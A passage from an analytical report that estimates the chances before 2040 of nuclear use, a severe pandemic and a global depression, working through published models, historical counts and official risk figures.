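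2. **False alarms.** Between 1977 and 1983, American warning systems produced 43 to 255 alarms a year that operators had to investigate. In some years two of these were serious enough for a further conference to assess the threat, and in other years none were.
3. **Alarms that reach the leaders.** In calm periods, satellites and radar normally both have to indicate an attack. In a crisis, one unresolved alarm may be enough. If operators need y minutes on average to resolve an alarm, and leaders have w minutes to decide, the chance that it is still unresolved when time runs out is e^(−w/y). With y = 3.5, this is 1% for a decision time of 16 minutes, but 100% if there is no time at all, as might happen with a missile from a nearby submarine.
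4. **The decision to launch.** Barrett and colleagues know of one case in which a false alarm led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response. In 1995 the Russian warning system mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible American missile, and Russia did not launch. With that one case, Laplace's rule gives an average launch chance of 1/3 in calm periods. For crises they have no cases, so the average is 1/2.

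The model multiplies the chances along each path and adds the results. Barrett and colleagues repeat the calculation 10,000 times, drawing each input from its range. The median is 0.9% a year and the mean 2%, with 90% of the results between 0.02% and 7%. Over 13 years, the median corresponds to 11% and the range to 0.3% to 61%. If leaders would never believe a false alarm outside a crisis, the median falls to 0.3% a year.

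The top of that range, 7% a year, is hard to reconcile with history, because it implies less than a 3% chance of getting from 1975, when the modelled systems were in place, to 2026 without an inadvertent launch. Barrett and colleagues use the absence of war only as a rough check on their average. Using it to update the results would remove much of the upper tail but hardly affect the lower end.

The inputs that most affect the uncertainty are the time available to decide, the number of serious false alarms, whether the apparent attack comes from land or from a submarine, and the chance that leaders would launch, but none of them dominates. If both countries keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders have more time to decide, and the median falls from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. A lower rate of false alarms helps less than one might expect, because with fewer past alarms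 that went no further, the modeled chance that each new one reaches the leaders is higher.

Barrett and colleagues note that their median is close to Hellman's earlier estimate of about 1% a year for nuclear war between the two countries from all causes. This is weak confirmation, because both estimates use the same crisis rate and Barrett's covers only false alarms. Barrett's estimate leaves out deliberate first use, which was the fear in 2022, and wars between other nuclear-armed states.

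### From one detonation to ten million deaths

Neither nuclear use nor a nuclear catastrophe, in which at least 10 million people die, has happened since 1945, so the zero count gives both the same chance, 7% or 14%. The true chances would be equal only if every nuclear use became a catastrophe. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed about 210,000 people by the higher estimates, and a catastrophe would have to kill almost 50 times as many.

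The chance that a first use grows that much depends on how it happens. A country that believes it is under full-scale attack may fire hundreds of warheads at once, so the launches in Barrett and colleagues' model would probably be catastrophes from the start. A country trying to avoid defeat on a battlefield might use one weapon and wait for the response.

Hellman assumes a 10–50% chance that first use in a Cuban crisis leads to full-scale war, which puts the chance of such a war at 0.02–0.5% a year, or 0.3–6% before 2040. Hellman acknowledges that it is hard to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. Applying the same 10–50% to the 7–14% chance of nuclear use estimated from the lack of any case since 1945 gives a 0.7–7% chance of full-scale war, but Hellman chose that range with Cuba in mind, and it may not fit other wars.

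There is some evidence of how leaders planned to act after a first use. In 1962 the Soviet leadership considered letting its commander in Cuba use battlefield nuclear weapons against an American landing, while keeping the longer-range missiles under Moscow's control. In the end it forbade him to use either. In October 2022, by Woodward's account, the American defence secretary warned Russia that if it used a nuclear weapon, the United States would reconsider its limits on arming Ukraine, and China and India would isolate Russia. Neither was a threat of nuclear retaliation, although President Biden had also warned of unspecified "catastrophic consequences".

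This suggests that both governments thought they could stop short of full-scale war, but plans are a poor guide to what happens under attack. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, Soviet officers shot down an American spy plane without the required permission.

A nuclear war could be catastrophic without involving the United States or Russia. India and Pakistan both have cities of more than 10 million people, and Bunn notes that some models predict a "nuclear fall", a milder version of nuclear winter, after a war between them. Hellman expects a first use in South Asia to be less likely to start a full-scale war than a first use between the United States and Russia. That may well be true, but it doesn't imply that a nuclear war confined to South Asia would kill fewer than 10 million people.

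### What changed in 2025 and 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, according to RAND's *New START’s Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump had turned down Russia's offer to keep observing the limits, and that negotiations on a replacement still hadn't begun by December.

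In November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms-control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The summit gives little reason to lower an estimate of the chance of nuclear use. The median participant in a survey by Williams, Karger and colleagues, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), did not expect summits between adversaries to change the risk of catastrophe.

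The treaty's expiry may also have changed less than it seems. Troitskiy told Tufts Now (2026) that without inspections the treaty had effectively stopped working before it ended. Troitskiy considers new types of delivery system, rather than larger arsenals, the main danger, because they could lead one side to think it has an advantage and take more risks in a crisis.

Other changes suggest a higher risk. Bunn says that China's nuclear force has more than tripled and that the wars against Iran have probably made Iran keener to get the bomb. At a forum in November, a Mexican diplomat warned that AI in military systems could leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis (Karim 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). Decision time is one of the most influential inputs in Barrett and colleagues' model, but the warning didn't include an estimate of how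 much time would be lost.

Neither Hellman's Cuban model nor the false-alarm model has an input for treaty limits, so neither can be used to estimate how much the end of New START should change the rate. In the false-alarm model, the treaty's end could affect the rate by changing how often crises occur. About half of the modelled risk arises during crises, so if they became twice as common, the total would rise by about half. But the model provides no evidence on whether the end of the treaty makes crises twice as common or has no effect on them.

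*Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) estimates how much the war in Ukraine raised nuclear risk. It compares the risk before the war to a game of Russian roulette every 15 years, and the risk during the war to one every year. If each game has the usual one-in-six chance of going wrong, that is a rise from 1.1% to 17% a year. Four more years of war have passed since then without nuclear use. At 17% a year, the chance of that was 48%, so it is only weak evidence against the estimate.

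We have no model that measures how the risk has changed, but the next table shows how much a change would matter. It combines the record of no nuclear use since 1945 with different assumptions about how the yearly risk from 2027 onwards compares with the average over that period.

| Yearly risk from 2027 | Chance of nuclear use before 2040, a = 1/2 | Chance of nuclear use before 2040, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
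| Half the past average | 4% | 7% |
| Same as the past average | 7% | 14% |
| Twice the past average | 13% | 24% |

Doubling the risk changes the estimate about as much as switching from one prior to the other.

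## Counting pandemics by severity

Epidemics, unlike nuclear attacks, have happened often enough to count. But nearly all were small, so the chance of a severe one depends on how much rarer epidemics become as they get deadlier. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) estimated this from four centuries of records in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*. A 2023 correction cut their estimate of the risk by more than half, so the figures in press coverage of the study are out of date.

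### From 395 epidemics to a yearly risk

Marani and colleagues found 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They have dates and death tolls for 182. Another 108 killed fewer than 10,000 people, and they have only dates for the other 105, though the sources suggest that these were small too. They merged outbreaks of the same disease that overlapped in time, so a plague that moved around Europe for decades counts once. They left out ongoing epidemics, such as HIV/AIDS, and any that vaccines or effective treatments ended. This removed everything after 1945, since it is often unclear what ended a modern epidemic.

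They ranked epidemics by intensity:

intensity = deaths / (duration in years × world population at the start)

COVID-19 had 3.5 million reported deaths in its first 72 weeks, which is 2.5 million a year, or 0.33 per thousand people alive. The 1918 influenza killed an estimated 32 million people over about three years, or 5.7 per thousand each year. HIV has killed more than 40 million people, but over more than four decades, so its average yearly death rate is lower than COVID-19's.

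The calculation has three steps:

1. Fit a curve to the intensities. Marani and colleagues used a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme events. At the upper end it becomes a power law, as Clauset's curve for wars does, and each doubling of intensity makes an epidemic about 39% less likely. The chance that an epidemic exceeds intensity i is 0.38 × (1 + 1.40 × (i − 0.001) / 0.0113)^(−1/1.40), where 0.38 is the share of epidemics large enough for the curve to cover. This gives 1 in 38 for COVID's intensity and 1 in 285 for that of 1918.
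2. Allow for several epidemics in a year. If each has a chance P of staying below i, the chance that all n of them do is P^n. The number of epidemics per year varied ninefold over the centuries, so they averaged this separately for each 20-year period.
3. Apply the latest outbreak rate. For the present risk they used the number of epidemics from 2000 to 2019, and assumed that the curve fitted to the years before 1945 still holds.

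In the corrected version, an epidemic as intense as COVID occurs every 129 years on average, which means a 0.78% chance each year and a 10% chance before 2040. An epidemic as intense as the 1918 flu occurs every 879 years on average, which means a 1.5% chance before 2040.

These figures depend heavily on the last step. They imply only about 0.3 new epidemics a year since 2000, or six in 20 years, compared with an average of 1.1 a year from 1600 to 1945. With the older average, the same curve would give a 3% yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as COVID, or 33% before 2040.

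A lower rate is plausible, because the list includes recurring diseases, such as plague, smallpox and cholera, that vaccines, antibiotics and clean water have since suppressed. But a rate based on about six epidemics could easily be wrong by a factor of two through chance alone. The published 95% range of 120 to 140 years reflects only errors in the historical records, which Marani and colleagues simulated by randomly changing each intensity by up to 50%.

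### Where the 38% and the 2% came from

Two figures from the study seem to contradict each other. The article gives a 38% chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 within a lifetime, which Marani and colleagues take to be 100 years. That is equivalent to 0.48% a year, or 6% before 2040. Penn's press release for Duke University, *Statistics say large pandemics are more likely than we thought*, gives 2% a year, or 23% before 2040. Gavi's *New study suggests risk of extreme pandemics like COVID-19 could increase threefold* treats the 38% as a consequence of the 2%, but a 2% chance each year would give 87% over 100 years.

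The two figures describe different events. The 2% is for an epidemic with COVID's actual death rate, and is rounded up from the original return time of 59 years. The 38% is for an epidemic as deadly as COVID would have been without measures such as quarantine and contact tracing. Marani and colleagues assume that COVID would then have been eight times as intense, based on modelling of what happened in some countries.

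The journal then published *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), which changed both. A forum post, *Linkpost Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, still quotes most of the original figures.

| Intensity of epidemic | Average gap, original | Chance before 2040 | Average gap, corrected | Chance before 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 as it happened | 59 years | 20% | 129 years | 10% |
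| COVID-19 without countermeasures | about 210 years | 6% | 523 years | 2.5% |
| 1918 influenza | 400 years | 3% | 879 years | 1.5% |
| 1918 influenza, if outbreaks triple | 127 years | 10% | 292 years | 4% |

Both the 38% and the 2% are out of date. The corrected lifetime chance is 17%, although the summary box on the article's first page still shows 38%. The corrected yearly chance of a 1918-scale pandemic since 1600 ranges from 0.11% to 0.89%, instead of 0.27% to 1.9%, and today's risk is at the bottom of that range.

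The second row may be a better guide to the future than the first, because the curve describes epidemics that ran their course without modern medicine and governments would respond to the next one. If countermeasures again cut deaths to an eighth, a disease would match COVID-19's actual death rate only if it would have killed 2.6 people per thousand each year without them. That would put the chance of a severe pandemic before 2040 at 2.5%. The factor of eight may not hold worldwide, so Marani and colleagues' method supports anything from 2.5% to 10%.

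The tripling in the last row is hypothetical. Other researchers had found that new diseases emerged more often between 1940 and 2000, and Marani and colleagues calculated the effect of a threefold increase, which they say could take decades. If the risk of an epidemic as intense as COVID rose steadily to three times its present level over 30 years, the chance of one before 2040 would be 14%. If the risk tripled immediately, the chance would be 26%.

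### A hundred thousand versions of next year

In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (2023), Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues used simulations because they think the historical record is too short to show how bad epidemics can get. The Center for Global Development, an American research institute, published the paper. Most of its authors worked for Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that also sells disease monitoring.

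Each simulation begins when an animal virus infects one person. The model gives the virus a contagiousness and a death rate, drawn from ranges based on past outbreaks, and tracks its daily spread through thousands of local populations connected by commuting and air travel. Countries respond at different speeds, depending on how prepared they are. According to the technical annex in Sharma's *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response*, vaccination begins at the earliest 180 days into an influenza pandemic, and between 120 and 600 days into one caused by a coronavirus like the one behind COVID-19.

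The estimate of how often new viruses appear also comes from history. The gaps between influenza pandemics, for example, range from 5 to 135 years. Madhav and colleagues used millions of simulated epidemics to assemble 100,000 versions of "next year". The yearly chance of a pandemic of a given size is the share of those versions in which one begins.

The annual chance of a pandemic with at least as many reported deaths as COVID-19 (6.5 million by the end of 2022) is 2–3%, or 23–33% before 2040. Madhav and colleagues repeat the 2–3% estimate in a later book version.

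Official counts miss many deaths. If we include unreported deaths from the virus, the simulations give a 4.2% yearly chance of at least 10 million deaths, or 43% before 2040. COVID-19 also passed that threshold. The World Health Organization estimated 14.8 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, and Madhav and colleagues infer that the virus directly caused 11 to 12 million of them.

Their annex puts the yearly chance of a 1918-scale pandemic below 0.001%, but it compares historians' estimates of all deaths in 1918 with only the reported deaths in the simulations. Marani and colleagues' figure of 32 million deaths, scaled to today's population, is about 140 million. When all deaths are counted, roughly 0.35% of the simulated years reach that toll, which implies a 4–5% chance before 2040, about three times Marani and colleagues' corrected estimate.

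Ginkgo keeps most of the model's code and data private, so outsiders can't rerun it. The model may overstate the risk, because one published input, R0, seems high. R0 is the number of people each patient infects when nobody is immune, and it affected the number of infections more than any other input in the sensitivity tests. About 91% of the simulated influenza viruses have an R0 above 1.7, while most published estimates for the pandemics of 1957, 1968 and 2009 are between 1.4 and 1.8.

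### The official British estimate

The *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the UK government's current list of serious threats. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the government puts the chance of a catastrophic pandemic within five years at 5–25%. If the risk stays the same, the chance of one before 2040 is 12–53%.

The range is wide because officials place each risk in one of five bands, and each band covers chances about five times as high as the band below. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) uses the same bands and explains that analysts choose one by considering precedents, expert opinion, models and planned countermeasures. Pulse Today's *Novel flu and coronavirus infections remain greatest health security threats* reports that the agency gives an influenza pandemic and a new coronavirus pandemic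 a 5–25% chance each. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is 10–44%. The register's 25% limit for pandemics of every kind then holds only if the two chances are no more than about 13% each.

It is also unclear how severe a pandemic the 5–25% refers to. The register describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" in which half the population falls ill. The Cabinet Office's *Pandemic*, an entry from an earlier edition, assumed that 2.5% of those people would die without countermeasures. This is 1.25% of the population, about the same as the lower estimates for 1918. Taken literally, the official figure implies at least a 1% yearly chance of a 1918-scale pandemic, nine times Marani and colleagues' estimate. Officials may instead have judged how likely any serious pandemic is and attached a severe scenario to it, so the 5–25% should not be used for the worst pandemics.

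### Why the estimates differ

The main estimates for a pandemic comparable to COVID-19 are far apart.

| Source | What counts | Yearly chance | Chance before 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marani and colleagues | COVID's death rate despite countermeasures | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| Marani and colleagues | COVID's death rate without countermeasures | 0.8% | 10% |
| Madhav and colleagues | COVID's reported deaths | 2–3% | 23–33% |
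| Madhav and colleagues | 10 million deaths, reported or not | 4.2% | 43% |
| UK government | A catastrophic pandemic in Britain | 1–5.6% | 12–53% |

The two studies differ more in how often they assume dangerous epidemics begin than in how they treat vaccines. Marani and colleagues use a low recent count for all diseases together, whereas Madhav and colleagues' simulations assume that influenza pandemics will continue at their historical rate and add new coronaviruses. Vaccines don't explain why the simulated risk is higher. The simulations include them, while Marani and colleagues' curve comes from epidemics that no vaccine ended, so this difference should make the simulated risk lower.

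The chance of another epidemic as severe as COVID also depends on how COVID's deaths are counted. Marani and colleagues compare its reported deaths with historians' estimates for older epidemics, which are meant to include everyone who died. Using the 14.8 million excess deaths instead nearly triples COVID's intensity. On their curve, an epidemic that intense occurs about once every 270 years, and the chance of one before 2040 falls from 10% to 5%.

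Both studies omit HIV, one because the epidemic hasn't ended and the other because the disease is now permanently established. It would be among the worst pandemics on record by total deaths. Madhav and colleagues say that HIV would once have belonged to the "unknown unknowns" that their model leaves out. They also exclude bacterial and insect-borne diseases, and call their estimates a lower bound for this reason.

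Simply counting severe pandemics gives an estimate between those of the two studies. There have been two since 1900, in 1918 and 2020, while the 1957 influenza probably wasn't severe enough to count. With a = 1/2, two in 127 years gives a 22% chance of another before 2040. If the record starts with the 1918 pandemic but doesn't count it, the chance is 16%. Two cases are too few to show which study is closer, because a constant annual chance of 0.78% would produce an average of one such pandemic in 127 years, and 2–3% would produce 2.5 to 3.8.

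For a severe pandemic before 2040, a chance of about 10–25% seems reasonable. This range includes the plain count, Marani and colleagues' higher figure, and the lower end of the simulated and official ranges. For a 1918-scale pandemic, the two studies suggest a chance of about 1.5–5%.

### Are new diseases becoming more common?

Spillover of animal viruses to humans seems to be increasing as people clear forests, keep more livestock and come into closer contact with wild animals. Madhav and colleagues cite research showing that outbreaks of some high-priority viruses are growing exponentially. Their simulations assume a constant rate, so they think the risk over the coming decades is probably higher than the simulations imply. The simulations also leave out future improvements in vaccines and monitoring, which would lower the risk.

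The number of outbreaks can rise without a proportional rise in pandemics. *Global, regional, and national impact of epidemic disasters on health workforce equality* counts 1,185 epidemics from 1990 to 2019, with increases in many poorer countries. That is about 40 a year, more than a hundred times the rate that Marani and colleagues' results imply for 2000–2019. Most of those outbreaks stayed small, and better detection may account for some of the increase.

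In mid-2026, the UK government cited Ebola and hantavirus as examples of emerging disease outbreaks, a category with a lower impact score than a pandemic. UKHSA also listed clade Ib, a newer form of mpox, among recent incidents in Britain. Ebola is unlikely to cause a severe pandemic because it spreads through direct contact. In Madhav and colleagues' simulations, Ebola and similar fevers kill about 1% as many people as respiratory viruses.

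### Laboratory leaks and deliberate release

Natural epidemics are a poor reference class for pandemics that people start. Marani and colleagues' death tolls come from before 1945, when nobody could engineer a virus. Madhav and colleagues leave out accidental and deliberate releases. Including these would require modeling the abilities and plans of terrorist groups and the safety practices of individual laboratories.

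Nobody is known to have started a pandemic deliberately. If the record begins in 1945, the formula for few events with a = 1/2 gives a 7% chance before 2040. But the years before anyone could build a virus are weak evidence about the risk once many people can. If the record begins in 2002, when researchers announced that they had built a poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, the chance rises to 19%, but only because the record is shorter.

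Smaller biological attacks are of little help in estimating the chance of a severe pandemic. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, but anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so the attack could not have started a pandemic.

Laboratory accidents are more common. The SARS virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, and health authorities contained it each time. As with nuclear near misses, a longer list of contained leaks would hardly change the estimated risk.

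The most useful cases are disputed. An influenza strain that spread worldwide in 1977 was almost identical to one from the early 1950s, so it probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, but it was mild. The origin of COVID-19 is unresolved. If it came from a laboratory, there has been one severe accidental pandemic since 1945, and the chance of another before 2040 is 20% with a = 1/2. If it didn't, the chance of one is 7%. COVID-19 counts once in the plain count of all severe pandemics, whatever its origin.

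Past death tolls are an even weaker guide to how bad an engineered pandemic could be. Those deaths came from diseases that evolved naturally, and someone designing a pathogen to kill would not be limited to what evolution produced. The threat can also change quickly, which is why the UK government assesses deliberate attacks over two years instead of five. Forecasts of AI-assisted biological attack therefore depend on judgements about what people will soon be able to do, and there are almost no past cases to check those judgements against.

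## Counting depressions, country by country and worldwide

Economists began counting depressions systematically to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe government bills over the long run. Investors will want a high return on shares if share prices occasionally collapse along with output, so the explanation depends on how often such collapses happen. In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (2006), Robert Barro found 60 cases in 35 countries in which output per person fell by at least 15%. That is a rate of 1.7% a year for each country, and the average fall was 29%.

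Barro and Ursúa (2008), in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, went further back, corrected much of the data and lowered the threshold to 10%. They found 152 falls in output in 36 countries, averaging 21%, and 95 falls in consumption in 24 countries, averaging 22%. Both counts give a rate of a little over 3.5% a year, which is higher than Barro's earlier figure mostly because of the lower threshold. If only falls of at least 15% count, the rate for output is 1.9% a year.

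At 3.7% a year, the unrounded rate for output, an average country has a 39% chance of a depression before 2040. At Barro's 1.7%, it has a 20% chance of a fall of at least 15%. The chance of a global depression is much lower than either figure and can't be calculated from them.

### Measuring from peak to trough

Barro and Ursúa measure a depression as the total fall in yearly output or consumption per person from a peak to the following low point. American output per person, for example, fell by 29% between 1929 and 1933. The fall can take several years, and lasts three and a half on average, although NBER's *Macroeconomic Crises Since 1870*, a short summary of their paper, describes the threshold as a fall of more than 10% "in a year".

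The yearly rate is the number of depressions divided by the number of years in which one could have begun. The output data cover 4,653 country-years. In 530 of these, the country was already in a depression, between a peak and a trough, which leaves 4,123 normal years. The 152 depressions therefore give a rate of 3.7% a year.

Some of the 152 output depressions would not have felt like depressions. American output per person had fallen by 16% by 1947 because the country stopped making weapons, but consumption hardly changed. In Britain, by contrast, output rose slightly during the Second World War while consumption fell by 17%. Barro and Ursúa also repeated the count after smoothing each series to remove most short dips and measurement errors, which cut the number of output depressions to 70. The smaller number may be the better guide to events that could delay a technology, since a brief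 dip gives companies less reason to abandon long projects.

Missing data bias the count downward, because governments often stop collecting statistics during the worst crises. Barro and Ursúa's *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters* (2011) adds China, Egypt, Russia and Turkey, which had 25 output depressions between them, bringing the total to 183 in 40 countries. Russian output per person fell by 62% during the First World War, the revolution and the civil war, and by 48% between 1989 and 1998.

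### Many countries, few separate events

Depressions in different countries are not independent of each other, which makes the country-by-country rate less useful for forecasting a global depression. The next table shows when the depressions happened in a slightly larger set of 39 countries from the 2008 paper.

| Period | Output depressions | Average fall |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1914 | 45 | 16% |
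| First World War | 27 | 21% |
| 1920s | 15 | 18% |
| Great Depression | 22 | 22% |
| Spanish civil war and late 1930s | 5 | 17% |
| Second World War | 25 | 36% |
| After the Second World War | 30 | 17% |

The two world wars and the Great Depression account for 74 of the 169 cases, and ten more reached their low point in 1920 or 1921. If depressions struck countries independently at 3.7% a year, about six of the 39 countries would enter one in any four-year period. The chance of 22 doing so would be less than one in a million. So the thousands of country-years contain only a handful of world events. A global depression is far more likely than it would be if depressions struck countries independently, but far less likely than a depression in any one country, because many of the other cases, such as Chile's in the 1970s and Argentina's in 2002, were local.

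The table also shows that rich countries have had few depressions since 1945. Of the 30 postwar cases, only six were in the 21 countries that Barro and Ursúa class as OECD members, a group of mostly rich economies. Two of those six were the American and British falls after wartime production ended. The same countries had 19 depressions before 1914. Better statistics may explain part of that contrast, since errors in old data can create falls that never happened. Barro and Ursúa think this is the main reason yearly growth in these countries appears steadier after 1948 than before 1914.

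### Which slumps were global?

Even the Great Depression barely meets the standard of a depression in most of the world's large economies at once. The seven largest economies of the time in the 2008 data were the United States, Germany, Britain, India, France, Japan and Italy. Output per person fell by 29% in the United States, 28% in Germany and 19% in France. In India consumption fell by 22%, although Barro and Ursúa leave that series out of their main analysis because it starts only in 1919. Neither output nor consumption fell by as much as 10% in Britain, Japan or Italy. Four of the seven therefore had a depression, or three without India.

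Other famous slumps do not qualify:

- **1873.** Contemporaries called the years after the financial panic of 1873 the "Great Depression", but prices fell much more than output. In the 24 countries for which Barro and Ursúa compare output with consumption, only Canada, France and Switzerland had a fall in output of at least 10% that ended in the late 1870s.
- **2008–09.** World output hardly changed in 2009, and the United States, Germany, Japan and China all avoided a depression.
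- **2020.** World output fell by about 3%. Output fell by about 10% in Britain and 11% in Spain, but by only about 2% in the United States, and it grew in China.

The result for 2020 depends partly on using yearly data. In Britain, France, Italy and India, output in the spring of 2020 was more than 10% below its pre-pandemic level, but much of the lost output returned within months. A count based on quarterly data might include 2020, but the older records are yearly, so a quarterly count isn't possible for the 19th century.

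The slump of 1920–21 comes closer than any of these. Output per person fell by 12% in the United States, 19% in Britain, 22% in Italy and 14% in Germany, where the fall ended in 1923. But the slump followed a world war and an influenza pandemic, which Barro and Ursúa suggest may have contributed to it. Counting it as a separate disaster would partly count those events twice.

### The chance of another one

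From 1870 to 2026 is 157 years. The formula for few events puts the chance of at least one global depression before 2040 at

1 − (157/170)^(a + k)

where k is the number of past cases and a is again the shape of the prior.

| What counts since 1870 | k | a = 0 | a = 1/2 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Great Depression | 1 | 8% | 11% | 15% |
| The Great Depression and 1920–21 | 2 | 15% | 18% | 21% |
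| The Great Depression and both world wars | 3 | 21% | 24% | 27% |
| Nothing, if the Great Depression just misses | 0 | 0% | 4% | 8% |

For a global depression not caused by a world war, 8–11% seems the most reasonable range. Because one case is on record, a = 0 is usable, whereas a = 1 would add an imaginary case that counts as much as the real one. The third row includes economic collapses caused by war, so it overlaps with the chance of a great-power war.

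Many economists would say that even 8% is too high, because governments have learned from the 1930s. Central banks now lend heavily to banks in a panic, most rich countries insure deposits, and governments borrowed on a huge scale to support incomes in 2008 and 2020. These policies are a plausible reason to expect fewer depressions, but the lack of a global depression since 1945 is weak evidence that the risk has fallen. At a rate of one per 157 years, the chance of 81 years without one is 60%. If the record starts in 1945 with no cases, the chance before 2040 is 7% with a = 1/2, close to the original 8%.

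The record since 1945 may overstate how well policy can prevent depressions. Governments had room to borrow in both 2008 and 2020, but public debt is now higher in most large economies, so they might be able to do less in a third crisis of that size. How much less is hard to say, because it depends on whether investors still want to buy government bonds in a panic, as they usually have.

### Stock-market crashes as a warning

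A rate based on 157 years doesn't account for conditions in December 2026. One way to account for them is to look at share prices, which often fall before or during a depression.

In *Stock-Market Crashes and Depressions* (2009), Barro and Ursúa counted 195 stock-market crashes and 84 depressions in 25 countries. They defined a crash as a loss of at least 25% after inflation, over one or more years. Of the 195 crashes, 58 (30%) coincided with a depression. In peacetime, 20% of crashes coincided with a depression, and 3% with a fall in output or consumption of at least 25%.

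In March 2009, when American share prices had roughly halved, Barro used this result in The Wall Street Journal to give the United States about a one-in-five chance of a depression. The country avoided one, but that is not much evidence against his estimate, which implied about an 80% chance of no depression.

The method has limits as a forecast. It matches crashes and depressions that happened at about the same time, whichever came first, so some of the crashes gave no advance warning. It also gives the odds of a depression in a single country, not worldwide. The chance of a global depression after a worldwide crash is probably well below 20%, because in 2008 share prices crashed in nearly every large economy but almost none of them had a depression.

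A crash also raises the risk of depression mainly over the next few years. If share prices halved in 2027, it would be reasonable to raise the estimate for 2027 to 2029 sharply, but there would be little reason to change the estimate for 2036. The absence of a crash today is equally weak evidence about the 2030s. Most countries will probably have at least one crash before 2040, and the long-run rate already includes the depressions that follow crashes.

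### Probabilities from option prices

The price of insurance against a crash is another source of current information. A put option gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price. If that price is far below the current share price, the option pays out only after a very large fall, so it should become more expensive when investors think a disaster is more likely.

Barro and Liao (2021), in *Rare Disaster Probability and Options Pricing*, derived a formula for such options in which the price is proportional to the probability of a disaster. They assumed that investors' risk aversion and the distribution of disaster sizes stay constant, so that monthly changes in price reflect changes in probability. Using American data from 1983 onwards and data for other countries, they found that the probability rose sharply around the October 1987 crash and peaked in the 2008–09 crisis.

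People will pay more for insurance against a depression than the odds alone would justify, because a dollar is worth more to them when they are poorer. The price of the insurance therefore overstates the probability of a depression. In the model in Barro and Ursúa's 2008 paper, where γ measures aversion to risk, losing a fraction b of consumption makes an extra dollar (1 − b)^(−γ) times as valuable. With γ = 3.5, the value needed to explain the historical returns on shares, a dollar in a depression is worth on average 3.9 times as much as a dollar in normal times.

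Suppose a contract pays one dollar if a depression begins within a year, and the true chance is 3.6%. Ignoring interest, investors in this model would pay about 14 cents for it. Anyone who read that price as a probability would put the chance at 14%. Correcting for this requires knowing γ. If γ is 3 instead of 3.5, a dollar in a depression is worth 3 times as much as a dollar in normal times, and the same 14 cents implies a chance of 4.7%.

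For the same reason, a rise in price can mean that investors consider a disaster more likely, that they expect it to be worse, or that they have become more afraid of the same risk. Barro and Liao's assumption rules out the last two explanations. That assumption may well fail in a panic, when the estimates move most. The crash of October 1987 is a reason for caution, because the American economy kept growing after it.

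Even a perfect reading of option prices would be of limited use for a forecast to 2039. Most traded options expire within a year or two, so their prices reflect investors' fears about the near future.

### What the official scenarios describe

In October 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast that the world economy would grow 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, down from 3.5% in 2025. Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, reports that strong AI investment is offsetting the energy shock from the war in the Middle East, which has kept oil above $100 a barrel. The forecast assumes that AI demand will moderate, according to Kurtenbach (2026) in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*.

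Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that the IMF expects the economies of Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar to shrink by at least 10% in 2026 because the war has closed the Strait of Hormuz. Each of these contractions would count as a depression in a country-by-country count. The closure has reduced world growth by only about 0.3 percentage points, because producers elsewhere raised output, Gulf exporters found other routes and buyers used up stocks. The IMF estimates that the reduction would have been 0.9 points without those responses.

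In one of the IMF's October scenarios, the AI boom collapses because AI disappoints or AI companies earn much less than expected, and investors lose confidence. American investment then falls, Asian exports suffer and share prices slump. World growth in 2028 would be up to 1.3 percentage points lower, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The IMF does not present this as a forecast or say how likely it is.

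The AI scenario falls far short of a depression. If growth in 2028 would otherwise be about 3.4%, the IMF's forecast for 2027, the world economy would still grow by about 2%, or a little over 1% per person. For world output per person to fall by 10% over three years, total output would have to shrink by about 2.6% a year. Growth would then be 6 points below the IMF's 2027 forecast in each of those years, while the AI scenario lowers it by 1.3 points in its worst year.

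The IMF's harshest scenario from April was no closer to a global depression. It assumed greater damage to energy infrastructure in the Middle East, and CGTN (2026) reported that world growth would fall to around 2% in 2026, with inflation above 6% by 2027. The October forecast has since superseded it.

The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates, according to 凤凰网, that American spending on data centres and related infrastructure will exceed $10 trillion over the seven years to 2032, or about 3.6% of the country's output each year. If all of it stopped at once and nothing replaced it, American output would directly fall by at most 3.6%, and by less in practice because much of the equipment is imported. That would be a severe recession, but only about a third of the fall that counts as a depression. The rest would have to come from knock-on effects, such as bank failures or households cutting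 spending after losing money on shares.

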